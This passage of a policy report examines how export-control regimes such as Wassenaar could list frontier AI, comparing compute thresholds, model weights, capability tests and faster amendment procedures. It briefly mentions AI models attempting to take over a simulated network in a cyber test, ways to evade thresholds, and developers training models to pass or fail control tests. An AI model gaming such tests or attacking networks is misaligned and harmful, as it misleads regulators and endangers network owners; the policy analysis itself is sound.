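Controls adopted outside the regime reached most Wassenaar members, but late. Once the EU list took effect in November 2025, the 26 EU countries in Wassenaar had common controls on at least some of the disputed technologies. The United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, Australia and Norway had their own, which brings the total to at least 32 of Wassenaar's 42 members. The other ten include South Korea, a major chip producer, as well as India, Türkiye and Russia. China, the main target of many of these controls, was never going to adopt them.

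For AI, the number of countries that adopt a control can be misleading, because it matters more if one producer is missing than if ten importers are. Even a control that every producer adopts can fail if they adopt it months apart, since buyers can stockpile in the meantime, as they did in 2023 when only three countries were involved.

Keeping controls in place is the harder problem. Removing an entry from the Wassenaar list requires every member's consent, just as adding one does, whereas a government can remove an entry from its own national list alone. The EU's 500 series falls somewhere between, because the Commission would have to amend the regulation to delete an item. It is unclear what would happen to later updates if a member state withdrew its commitment.

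Even a Wassenaar entry on AI chips would not have stopped Washington from approving the H200 sales, because members remain free to license what they list. A coalition that wants its AI controls to last would have to agree on when to refuse a licence and how much warning members must give before changing policy. Neither the licence exception nor the EU's list contains either rule.

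## Whether frontier AI can be described in a control list

No regime or coalition has announced a control on trained AI models. Faster decisions would not help if nobody could write a control list entry for them. An exporter must be able to tell from the entry whether an item needs a licence, and an official who checks later should reach the same answer. This is easiest when the entry names something measurable.

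### How the regimes measured computers

The closest precedent is the limit on computers. CoCom's measure, composite theoretical performance, started from the number of operations a processor could in theory complete each second. Engineers multiplied this rate by 1/3 + *W*/96, where *W* was the word length, the number of bits the processor handled at once. A 64-bit operation therefore counted in full and a 32-bit operation as two thirds. They then added up the adjusted rates of all the processors in a machine, with a discount for extra ones, and gave the total in millions of theoretical operations per second, or Mtops.

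Ordinary products soon exceeded the limits. From 1998, American law required companies to notify the government before exporting a computer above 2,000 Mtops to any of about 50 countries, including China and Russia. In 1999 Apple released a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, that exceeded this figure. President Clinton had already announced a higher limit that summer, but by law it could not take effect until 180 days after he notified Congress.

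Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush announced five increases to the limit in two and a half years. It rose to 6,500 in July 1999, 12,500 in February 2000, 28,000 in August 2000, 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 in January 2002. Whenever the limit lagged behind the computers on the market, exporters had to file paperwork for machines that anyone could buy in a shop.

In 2005 Wassenaar members replaced their old measure of computer performance with "adjusted peak performance". It counts only calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more, the kind scientists use to simulate weather or nuclear explosions. The formula multiplies a processor's peak rate by 0.9 if it is a vector processor, which works on many numbers at once, and by 0.3 if it is not. The result is given in weighted teraflops, where a teraflop is a trillion calculations per second.

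| Plenary | Limit in weighted teraflops |
|---|---|
| 2005 | 0.75 |
| 2011 | 3 |
| 2013 | 8 |
| 2014 | 12.5 |
| 2015 | 16 |
| 2017 | 29 |
| 2022 | 70 |

Members raised the limit seven times in 17 years, counting a rise to 1.5 between the first two rows, and it doubled about every two and a half years on average. So a consensus regime can keep updating a number when every member gains from the change. But the computing power used to train the largest AI models has grown faster, doubling about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to monitor and restrict AI hardware.

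The measure also fits AI badly, because companies train and run models mostly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Nvidia's B300 chip performs more than twice as many 16-bit operations per second as the older H100, but Nvidia removed most of the B300's capacity for 64-bit work. By Nvidia's published figures, eight H100s together rate well over 200 weighted teraflops, while eight B300s rate about 9, which is below the limit of 70. A server with eight B300s would therefore need no licence under this entry alone. To control AI hardware, Wassenaar members would have to agree on a new measure as well as a new limit.

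### What governments could list

There are four candidates, and they become harder to measure as they get further from hardware.

| Candidate | What an exporter could measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Operations per second, adjusted for bit length | Buyers can combine many weaker chips |
| Model weights | Parameter count, training compute | The file does not record how much compute went into it |
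| Training know-how | Very little | Engineers carry it in their heads |
| Access to a running model | Amount of use, identity of the customer | The model itself never crosses a border |

Of the parts of frontier AI, chips fit a control list best. The American measure, total processing performance, multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a rating of roughly 15,800. Any engineer or foreign government with the data sheet can repeat the calculation.

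Manufacturers can also design around a precise limit. The American rule of 2022 covered a chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the transfer speed cut to 400, and sold it in China. Officials dropped the speed condition a year later. In a consensus regime, any member could have objected to that correction.

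An engineer can open a model's weight file and count its parameters, the individual numbers in it. At one byte each, the 2.8 trillion parameters of Moonshot's Kimi K3 would fit on one hard drive, taking up 2.8 terabytes. Training compute is harder to establish because the file doesn't record it. Engineers estimate it with the formula *C* ≈ 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) and *D* is the number of tokens in its training.

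Under the formula, a very large model can take relatively little compute to train if it uses only a small share of its parameters for each token, as many large models do. A model that used all of its 2 trillion parameters for every token would pass 10^26 operations after about 8 trillion tokens. A model of the same size that used 50 billion parameters per token would need only 9 × 10^24 operations to train on 30 trillion tokens, less than a tenth as many.

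Officials would mostly have to rely on the developer to report the total accurately. Ansari finds that existing rules in Europe and America have relied on self-reported figures, with no independent technical check. Cloud companies' billing records could provide some evidence, though not for a developer that owns its data centres or spreads the work over several providers. Tamper-resistant counters on the chips would be better, but Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to deploy them widely.

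Training know-how includes data recipes, code and experience of what goes wrong in a large training run. Wassenaar's lists normally control know-how only if it is specifically responsible for reaching a controlled level of performance. That test works for a coating that lets a turbine blade survive higher temperatures. But a method for training AI models may work at every size, so an exporter could plausibly argue that it is not specific to models above the controlled level.

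People can also take the know-how abroad without sending anyone a file. Manus, a company that developed AI agents in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December Meta announced it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion, and in April 2026 the Chinese government prohibited the purchase. The Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) argues that this case strongly influenced the new draft controls.

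Access to a running model fits a control list worst, because there is no shipment to inspect. A government can require the provider to check who its customers are, but Ansari notes that a customer turned away by one company can divide the work among several others.

### The American entry for model weights

The outgoing Biden administration made the first attempt to list frontier models in January 2025. Its AI Diffusion Rule created entry 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The number follows Wassenaar's system, in which "4" stands for computers and "E" for technology, so weights could go on the existing list without a new heading.

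The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also brought some foreign models under American control by treating a data centre like a factory and the weights as its product. If a company abroad trained a model above the threshold on controlled American chips, the weights needed an American licence wherever they were sent next. Fine-tuning the model, or compressing it by storing its numbers less precisely, did not remove the control.

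Companies headquartered in listed allied countries could receive weights without a licence if they kept them in a facility that met set security requirements. If a cloud provider helped a company from outside those countries train a model above the threshold, the provider had a duty to ask whether the customer planned to export the model.

The rule exempted open models, whose developers publish the weights, and closed models weaker than the best open one. Otherwise, American companies would have needed licences to export models that foreign buyers could match with a free download. The second exemption would also have expanded as open models improved, without anyone amending the threshold.

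The Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced the rule, so nobody learned how well the entry worked. The bureau formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, in the same document as its new restrictions on remote access to chips.

### China's Announcement No. 48

China published its draft AI entries in Announcement No. 48 on 16 October 2026. 商务部 (2026), the commerce ministry, invited comments until 15 November. Chinese press accounts describe three tests for the core technology of large models, any one of which would be enough to restrict its export:

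- at least 10^26 operations of training compute;
- at least 2 trillion parameters;
- world-leading capability, which 荣 reports as a place in the global top ten.

*China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026), an Associated Press report published by PBS News, confirms the parameter limit. It refers to "certain world-leading capabilities" but does not mention a ranking. *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026), from the trade publication DIGITIMES, also describes the targets as top-ranked models.

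The ban on exporting models trained on sensitive national data applies regardless of a model's size. It covers models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", while exports of models trained on "important data" would only be restricted. Other countries could not easily copy this test because each would need its own version of China's data categories.

The announcement included an interim registration rule that applied immediately. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register before they sell ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or come under foreign control, and must state the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. The rule also covers exports already under way. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to 玉渊谭天's *中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary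 from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster.

According to the commentary, officials began work in the first half of 2026, so they took about four to ten months to produce the public draft. Two lawyers who took part said that the officials kept adjusting the technical criteria for some AI entries as the industry changed. Changes like these to a Wassenaar proposal have to go back to every member.

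Most foreign customers would notice little change. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, a commerce ministry spokesperson said that online access to a restricted model is not an export of technology, but installing the model on servers abroad is. A Chinese company that installs the model on its own cloud servers abroad could get an automatic licence. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) likewise concludes that Beijing wants more oversight of transfers and deployment, not of ordinary use.

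### The overlap between the two

Both governments set the threshold at 10^26 operations, exempted published models, and controlled transfers of the technology rather than ordinary online use. A Wassenaar drafter could therefore start from a single sentence covering the unpublished weights of any model trained with at least 10^26 operations. Two rival governments have already accepted that wording, an advantage most new proposals lack.

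The ministry said that China had followed international practice, so its officials may have borrowed the American figure. Negotiators often settle on a number that is already familiar, so the shared number is not evidence that danger begins at 10^26. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 for its extra safety duties, though some researchers have recommended raising that to 10^26.

The two governments also had different aims. The United States sought to keep powerful models from China while sharing them with allies. China says its catalogue is not directed at any country, though it promises easier terms for technology that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization need for joint work. The Chinese approach is closer to Wassenaar's founding promise not to target particular states. But China is not a Wassenaar member, and the United States has withdrawn its entry, so no member government has an entry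 of this kind in force to propose.

### Where a compute threshold fails

Suppose Wassenaar members agreed on 10^26 anyway. If the largest training runs double in size every six months, they would grow 32-fold during the 30 months that a successful proposal takes, at best, to reach EU law. They would grow 512-fold during the 54 months that a proposal takes if it uses all its permitted years.

The control would still cover the strongest models, but it would also cover many that had become ordinary, as the American limit on computers covered the Power Mac. Governments solved this problem for computers by raising the limit. They gave up little, because a machine below the new limit was no more powerful than it had been before.

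With AI, raising the threshold is riskier because developers keep finding ways to achieve the same capability with less compute. If better algorithms halve the compute needed each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 2.5 × 10^25 in two years, and a model with that capability would not need a licence even if the threshold had stayed at 10^26. Members would face pressure both to raise the threshold to exempt ordinary models and to lower it to cover dangerous ones.

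Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, makes compute thresholds easier to get around. The smaller model can acquire much of the larger one's skill in a particular field with a fraction of the compute. The American rule covered modified weights, but a distilled model can have entirely new ones. A drafter could add the larger model's training compute to the smaller one's total, but the exporter would then have to know which models had produced its training data. That is difficult when the public web contains a lot of AI-generated text. Ansari lists distillation, fine-tuning and splitting up a training run as ways around the existing thresholds.

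Users can also improve a model's performance after export. A model often does better if it spends longer on a problem or makes many attempts, and a threshold for training compute does not count this extra computation. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American government test in which AI models tried to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten. If each K3 attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, about the same as with a single attempt using a leading closed model.

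That calculation overstates what K3 can do. One success in ten is an unreliable estimate, and repeated attempts on a real network may fail for the same reason each time or alert its owner. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has found that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Still, computing budgets matter enough that a limit on training alone is an incomplete measure of what a buyer can do.

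Chip controls partly cover this gap, because running a model many times also takes hardware. But governments may set limits for chips and models that don't match. About 760 H100s, the limit in the November 2026 rule on remote access, would take roughly a year to perform 10^25 training operations at 40% of their peak speed, and ten years to perform 10^26. A government that combined this chip limit with a 10^26 limit on models would refuse some customers the chips to train models that it would let them import freely.

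### Weights that anyone can download

Kimi K3 is the hardest case for any control list. Moonshot introduced it on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the full weights by 27 July. A government that considered the model dangerous would have had 11 days to act. After that, people anywhere could keep copies, and a government could not recall them by requiring a licence.

Wassenaar's lists already exempt technology and software in the public domain. China's draft has a similar exemption, and future open releases would qualify for automatic licences, according to 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). This greatly narrows what the draft would restrict. 荣 names Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 as Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters, but the first two have open versions, so only ERNIE 5.0 lacks the exemption. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 1.6 trillion parameters, would be covered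 by the restrictions because of its ranking, but it is also open.

The exemption for published models lets a company avoid the control by releasing its model to everyone, including the buyers the control was meant to stop. Removing the exemption would require governments to license publication, which would affect researchers and small companies and, in some countries, raise free speech questions. China also has a commercial reason to keep the exemption, because its companies have gained many users abroad through open models.

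Open weights also revive the foreign availability objection, though it is weaker for closed models that are much more capable than K3. On ExploitBench, the benchmark of V8 flaws that British and American testers used in July, K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for the previous best open model. Woodward and Rogoyski note that K3 remained well behind the closed models, though the gap was narrowing.

A listing would therefore be most useful for abilities that no open model has yet, and only until one does. If that takes a year, a control that needs 30 months to reach national law would take effect after an open model already had the ability. The American exemption for closed models weaker than the best open one would at least have removed outdated controls automatically. The Chinese ministry promises to remove technologies from its catalogue once they are no longer advanced, according to 央视新闻's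 *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), but officials would have to decide on each removal.

A top-ten test also updates itself, but it would leave exporters less certain about whether they need a licence. An exporter could sign a contract for a model ranked eleventh and need a licence the next week because a competitor withdrew a higher-ranked one. The test would also cover ten models however many were dangerous. A consensus regime would have to choose whose ranking to use, which would give that ranking's publisher influence over members' trade.

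### Controlling the use instead

Catch-all controls avoid the problem of defining frontier AI. Exporters need a licence for any item, listed or not, if they know that the buyer will use it for certain purposes, such as a missile programme. Most Wassenaar members have such controls for military uses and weapons of mass destruction, and could apply them to a new model on the day of its release.

End-use controls work best when a seller knows its customer. A company that installs a closed model for a foreign defence ministry knows who will use it. A cloud provider with a million accounts knows much less about each customer, and a developer that publishes its model's weights may never learn who downloaded them. A buyer's stated purpose also gives little assurance about later use, because the same model can translate letters and look for flaws in a power company's network.

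China's draft makes intended use a criterion in the control list. An agent above a certain performance level would move from restricted to banned if the developer built it specifically or mainly for a sensitive use such as defence. This test is easier to apply because it depends on the developer's design, which officials can examine before export. It would miss a general-purpose agent that a foreign army adapted for its own use.

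The draft would also ban exports of technology for AI-driven generation of malicious code, but only restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities. Defenders and attackers both look for vulnerabilities, as Wassenaar's members learned from their entry on intrusion software. A developer whose model both finds vulnerabilities and generates malicious code would need to know how to distinguish the two activities.

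Another drawback of catch-all controls for a consensus regime is that each government judges for itself what it knows about a buyer and which uses are worrying, so the same sale may need a licence in one country and not in another. Members could agree on a common list of worrying uses, but naming particular countries' companies, as the American rule on remote access does, would break Wassenaar's founding promise.

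### Testing what a model can do

The most direct approach is to list models by their dangerous abilities, as measured by a test. This would also meet Wassenaar's requirement of military significance better than a compute threshold would. A model that can break into a defended network is plainly of interest to an army, but a figure of 10^26 operations does not show whether a model is useful for weapons.

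China's draft already does something like this for agents. According to 荣, it would restrict planning technology that can divide a job into at least 20 steps with at least 80% accuracy and a 90% success rate on the steps. Other criteria cover coordinating at least 60 agents at once and using at least 200 outside tools, each with its own accuracy requirements.

An agent's success rate is harder to use as a control limit than a laser's power. Any competent laboratory will measure the same power for a given laser, but an agent's success rate depends on which jobs the tester sets. An agent that completes 95% of the steps in booking a trip may complete 40% of those in repairing a database. Unless the control-list entry specifies the jobs, an exporter can advertise the product with results from easy jobs and avoid a licence by testing it on hard ones.

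Governments have shown that they can test AI models quickly. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 came out on 23 July, a week after Moonshot introduced the model and four days before the deadline for publishing its weights. But the assessment based K3's cyber capability score on the 41 V8 tasks alone. K3 failed to run code of its choosing in any of them, but even if the tasks were a fair and independent sample, that result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

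Members could find it harder to agree on a capability test than on a numerical threshold. With a number, they can settle somewhere in the middle, as they do with the power of a laser. For a test, they would have to agree on the tasks, the pass mark, how much computing time the model gets, whether its safeguards are on and who runs the test. Negotiators could trade one point for another, but each point also gives a reluctant member something to object to. Models would soon master the tasks, and members would have to negotiate new ones.

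If the control list used a capability test to define controlled AI models, members would have to publish the test for exporters to classify their own products, and developers could then train their models to pass or fail it. If members kept the test secret, exporters would depend on government laboratories, which many of the 42 members lack. A good test of hacking ability may also include working attacks on widely used software. The United States and Britain can share such material with each other, but they are unlikely to give it to an Experts Group that includes Russia.

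A compute threshold can still be useful if governments use it only to choose which models to examine more closely. The EU's AI Act works roughly this way for safety duties, presuming that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities". In an export control, a similar presumption would let a developer avoid the licence requirement by showing that its model lacked the abilities that worry governments. Members would need to agree only on the threshold, and each government could run its own tests. This approach would still miss a small distilled model below the threshold, and one government might clear a model that another would have restricted.

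## Which consensus designs could match the pace of AI

A new AI control is quick enough if, on the day exporters have to obey it, its definition of a frontier model still separates the models that worry governments from those that anyone can get. How long governments have to adopt it depends on how fast AI improves and how much improvement the drafters allowed for.

### How much AI changes during a delay

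METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, tracks their progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, time horizons will grow by a factor of 2^(*D*/3.6) during a delay of *D* months.

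| Delay | Months | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| One yearly Wassenaar cycle | 12 | About 10 times |
| Transistor design software, proposal to American enforcement | 19 | About 39 times |
| American draft to EU law, best case | 30 | About 320 times |
| Three years | 36 | About 1,000 times |
| American draft to EU law, using all three permitted years | 54 | About 33,000 times |

In November 2026, the best public models could complete tasks that take a person up to 27 hours. A tenfold increase would raise that to 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, and a thousandfold increase would raise it to 13 working years. Nobody has a test for tasks that long, and the last row mostly shows that the formula breaks down over long periods.

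By the same formula, drafters who leave room for the horizon to grow by a factor of *G* have 3.6 × log₂*G* months before models exceed what the text allows for. Room for fourfold growth lasts about seven months, and room for hundredfold growth lasts two years. Each further doubling of the allowance adds only 3.6 months.

### How far to trust the figure

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that they are tidier than most real work. A time horizon is therefore more relevant to a control on hacking ability than to one on biological weapons. Even in hacking, it does not measure danger, so a model with ten times the horizon is not necessarily ten times as dangerous.

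The doubling time is also uncertain. The horizon grew from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours 20 months later, which is one doubling every 4.2 months, or about sevenfold growth a year. That comparison is rough because METR has since added harder tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. Changing a 3.6-month doubling time by 10% in either direction would put yearly growth between eight and 13 times. Individual horizons were less certain, and a systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about four months of progress at the current pace.

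Equal multiples of a time horizon may not be equal steps in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person two minutes were almost as hard for the models as those that take 30, so the tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 was much easier than the one from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models passed 30 minutes long ago, so this casts more doubt on the early part of the trend than on the recent part.

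Critics and METR's own researchers disagree about whether the trend will slow down or speed up. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's trend with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal time horizon and 41 times Google's. If the estimates and OpenAI's horizon grew at the same rate, the 33-fold gap would give governments an extra 18 months. Naam finds that OpenAI's horizon has also grown more slowly, which would give them even longer. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR study of Anthropic, which found capabilities advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, probably mostly because AI now helps with the research. Epoch AI also found an acceleration, but cautions that it may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard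 to check.

Whatever the exact doubling rate, delay does more harm to a threshold than to a category. Once members have listed "unpublished model weights", only the threshold for that entry goes out of date. The designs below all keep some role for general agreement, but they differ in whether they speed up adding categories or only updating thresholds.

### Leaving the numbers to experts

Members could agree on a category by consensus and let a technical panel set its threshold. Suppose Wassenaar members listed model weights with a threshold of 10^26 training operations and allowed the panel to move it anywhere between 10^25 and 10^27. The panel could then act at each session of the Experts Group without waiting for the December plenary. A two-thirds voting rule would also prevent any single government from holding up a change within that range, whereas a unanimity rule would only remove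 the wait for the plenary.

The European Commission can already amend the EU control list itself, and it can change the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act without a full parliamentary vote, as Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. They want regulators everywhere to have similar powers, and propose that regulators adjust the threshold whenever a model reaches a given level on a broad set of tests with less compute than its predecessors needed. Regulators would need a wide safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

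A panel could probably keep up with the testing. METR typically needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model. But models can become too capable for the test to measure, and in May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Members would have to give the panel more power, letting it replace the test as well as change the threshold.

A state that insists on a veto might accept this design because it could still refuse the category or demand a narrow range, and it would still decide its own licences. The Netherlands, for example, might let a panel adjust the limits for lithography machines if the range excluded the older models that ASML sells to China. However, a narrow range goes out of date quickly, while a wide one makes the original agreement harder to reach. Delegation also would not help add a category that Russia has already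 blocked.

### Tacit acceptance in shipping

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, had a different problem. Governments adopted changes to its safety rules but then failed to ratify them. Under its early treaties, an amendment usually needed formal acceptance by two thirds of the member states. Governments adopted amendments to the 1960 Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) six times between 1966 and 1973, but according to IMO's *Conventions*, none received enough acceptances to take effect.

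Amendments to the IMO's founding treaty still require formal acceptance. Those adopted in November 1993 took until November 2002 to enter into force, according to i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, a legal reference work. It listed a further set, from December 2021, as "not yet in force".

The 1974 version of SOLAS made acceptance the default for amendments to its technical chapters. Once governments adopt an amendment, it counts as accepted after two years, or after a different period of at least one year if two thirds of those voting choose one. According to the treaty text on i-law, governments can block the amendment by objecting if they make up more than a third of the members or if their merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.

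According to IMO, amendments usually take 18 to 24 months to enter into force. Governments have also used the procedure to add new subjects. In 2014 they added a chapter on checking that states comply, which took effect in January 2016, and another on ships in polar waters, which took effect in January 2017. But governments can also choose a slower schedule, and they decided to bring most changes into force together every four years so that shipowners could plan. Amendments adopted in May 2016 therefore did not take effect until 1 January 2020, the same day as amendments adopted two years later, according to i-law's dates.

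Wassenaar would gain from copying the objection threshold but little from copying the two-year wait, since plenary decisions need no ratification. If a new entry took effect unless more than a third of the 42 members objected, blocking it would take 15 governments instead of one. The silence procedure of 2004 had no such threshold.

The tonnage clause would be awkward to adapt to AI, where the closest equivalent might be a share of computing power. Since the United States and China control most of the computing power used for AI, and China is not a member, the United States could probably block any entry alone. This might persuade Washington to accept the clause, but it would give other members a reason to refuse.

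Under SOLAS, a government that objects in time does not have to apply an amendment, even if it takes effect for everyone else. This makes the procedure easier to accept for states inclined to use a veto, but it is riskier for export controls than for shipping. A country can detain an unsafe foreign ship in its ports, whereas a Wassenaar member cannot stop another member's exports. The effect of an opt-out therefore depends on what the objecting country makes. Russia produces no advanced AI chips for export, so a chip control could work almost as well without its participation, but a control on lithography machines would fail if the Netherlands opted out.

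### Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, has separate procedures for tightening a limit and for adding a substance. To tighten a limit, governments circulate a proposal six months before their yearly meeting and try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt it by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The new limit then binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after the treaty's depositary notifies them. To add a substance, governments have in practice amended the treaty, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it.

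At three meetings, governments used both procedures at once.

| Meeting | Changed limits took effect | New controls took effect |
|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | March 1991, after 8 months | August 1992, after 25 months |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | September 1993, after 10 months | June 1994, after 19 months |
| Beijing, December 1999 | July 2000, after 8 months | February 2002, after 27 months |

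In 1987 developed countries promised to halve their use of the main CFCs, the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. The adjustments agreed in 1990 committed them to a complete phase-out by 2000, and those agreed in 1992 brought the date forward to 1996.

Governments have agreed on these adjustments by consensus, without a vote. The possibility of a vote probably helped, because a lone objector had nothing to gain by holding out. Russia faced a similar prospect when it dropped part of its proposal on Novichoks.

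Reluctant countries had other reasons to accept the procedure. Developing countries got extra time to comply and a fund to cover their costs, and rich countries could not outvote them because a separate majority of developing countries was required. Members also restricted trade in the controlled substances with countries outside the treaty. An AI regime could borrow the double majority by requiring one majority among the states that make chips or frontier models and another among the rest. The producing states could then block a change together, but no single one could block it unless there were very few of them.

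The procedure is better suited to changing an AI threshold, such as lowering a compute limit as algorithms improve, than to adding an AI category. A new type of AI system would still need an amendment and a wait of about two years. The ozone treaty also had an easier task because industry found substitutes for CFCs, and a government gives up less by restricting a product its companies can replace.

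### Majority votes on drugs

The UN's drug treaties are the closest existing model for adding new items by vote. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of 53 elected states, decides which substances to control. Adding a narcotic under the 1961 treaty takes a simple majority of those voting. Adding a psychotropic drug under the 1971 treaty, or a chemical used to make drugs under the 1988 treaty, takes two thirds of the Commission's members. More than 180 countries have joined each treaty, so most must apply decisions they had no vote on.

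A government or the World Health Organization (WHO) starts the process, and experts assess the substance before the Commission votes. In October 2016 the United States asked for controls on two chemicals used to make fentanyl. The Commission approved the controls in March 2017, and they took effect that October. The new trade control took 12 months from request to entry into force, seven months less than the quickest Wassenaar case.

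Voting also allows decisions that consensus would rule out. In December 2020 the Commission removed cannabis from the strictest schedule of the 1961 treaty by 27 votes to 25, with one abstention. But that vote came almost two years after the WHO recommended the change. The Commission scheduled mephedrone, a synthetic stimulant, in March 2015, almost five years after Britain banned it in April 2010. Majority voting prevents a single member from blocking a decision, but someone still has to request an assessment of the item and experts still have to carry it out.

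The Commission can add substances this quickly because the treaties already define the test for adding them. Under the 1971 treaty, the experts consider whether a drug can cause dependence and harm similar to those caused by drugs already listed. Members of an AI regime could likewise agree once on a test, such as whether a system substantially helps an attacker break into defended networks, and then vote on each kind of system that might meet it. They would still face the problems with capability tests described earlier, but they would not have to negotiate a new treaty text each time.

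Governments accepted majority voting on drugs partly because almost all of them wanted to suppress the trade. They also kept some protection, since a country can decline part of the controls on a newly listed psychotropic drug if it explains its exceptional circumstances, and it can ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review the listing. Majority voting would be harder to agree on for AI because most Wassenaar members make no frontier models. A simple majority could restrict American exports without restricting any of their own, so the United States would have as much reason as Russia to insist on a veto.

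### Interim controls that lapse

A regime could also let a new control start at once and require consensus only to keep it. The United States has done this nationally since April 2012 with the 0Y521 series, a holding category for items that no existing entry covers. Officials can use it if an item gives the country a significant military or intelligence advantage, or for foreign policy reasons. The control can take effect on publication and lasts for one year, after which the item leaves the category unless the control is extended. The Bureau of Industry and Security can extend it for a second and third year if the United States has submitted a proposal to the relevant regime. After that, a senior official must make a special finding to extend it.

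In January 2020 the bureau used the series to control software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite and aerial images. Exporters immediately needed a licence to send it to any country except Canada. The bureau extended the control a year later while it sought a matching one at Wassenaar, but no such control appears in the plenary chairs' summaries since 2022.

The 1961 drug treaty provides an international precedent by letting the Commission ask members to apply controls provisionally while the WHO completes its assessment. Wassenaar members have also used temporary entries, such as the one on sub-orbital craft, but they needed consensus to adopt them.

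An interim procedure for AI might work like this:

1. A group of members, perhaps ten, sponsors an entry and publishes the text.
2. The entry takes effect after 60 days unless a third of the members object.
3. It lapses after 18 months unless the plenary confirms it by consensus.
4. Sponsors cannot reintroduce the same entry for two years after it lapses.

A state that insists on a veto would still have one, but would use it at the end of the process instead of the beginning. The fourth rule would stop sponsors from renewing a temporary control forever. The state's companies could lose sales for 18 months at most, and its government could still grant them licences under national discretion.

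The final veto would often do little harm in AI. At the present rate, the time horizon grows about 32-fold over 18 months. If an open model matched the controlled one within a year, the control would have served its purpose before the vote. Interim controls therefore suit models better than chipmaking tools, which would still be useful to a buyer after an 18-month wait.

Acting quickly can harm allies. The American directive of June 2026 cut them off within hours. Sixty days would give companies time to check their customers and governments time to list trusted partners, but that would be too slow to stop a developer that plans to publish its weights in 11 days, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.

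Russia would also have to agree to this procedure before Wassenaar could adopt it. Russia is blocking entries because they may turn into sanctions, so it has little reason to allow temporary ones. The EU, or the countries in the American licence exception, could adopt a similar procedure among themselves without Russia's agreement.

### Thresholds that adjust by formula

Members could instead write future changes into the control list entry, as Congress did in American merger law. Companies must notify the government of deals above a certain size, which Congress set at $50 million in 2000. Since 2005 officials have adjusted the figure each year in line with the size of the economy, and it reached $126.4 million in 2025 without another vote.

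For AI, the threshold might fall in step with the compute needed for a given capability. If the threshold starts at *T*₀ and the compute needed halves every *h* months, the threshold after *t* months is *T*₀ × 2^(−*t*/*h*). A threshold that starts at 10^26 operations, with a halving time of 12 months, would fall to 1.25 × 10^25 after three years.

The difficulty is predicting *h*. If the compute needed really halved every eight months, a developer could reach the same capability after three years with about 4.4 × 10^24 operations. Any model trained with compute between that figure and the threshold would escape the control. A formula based on measured progress, like the adjustment that Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest, would avoid this error, but someone has to measure that progress. The design then starts to resemble an expert panel with less discretion.

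A formula has one advantage over the panel for governments that distrust each other, because each can see the whole future path before consenting and nobody can manipulate it later. It could also stop a single objector from keeping an outdated number in place, as the present rules allow. If the number changed automatically and members needed consensus to stop it, one objector could keep the updates going. But a formula cannot add a category, and a bad formula would be as hard to correct as the entry on intrusion software was.

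### Counting from the proposal

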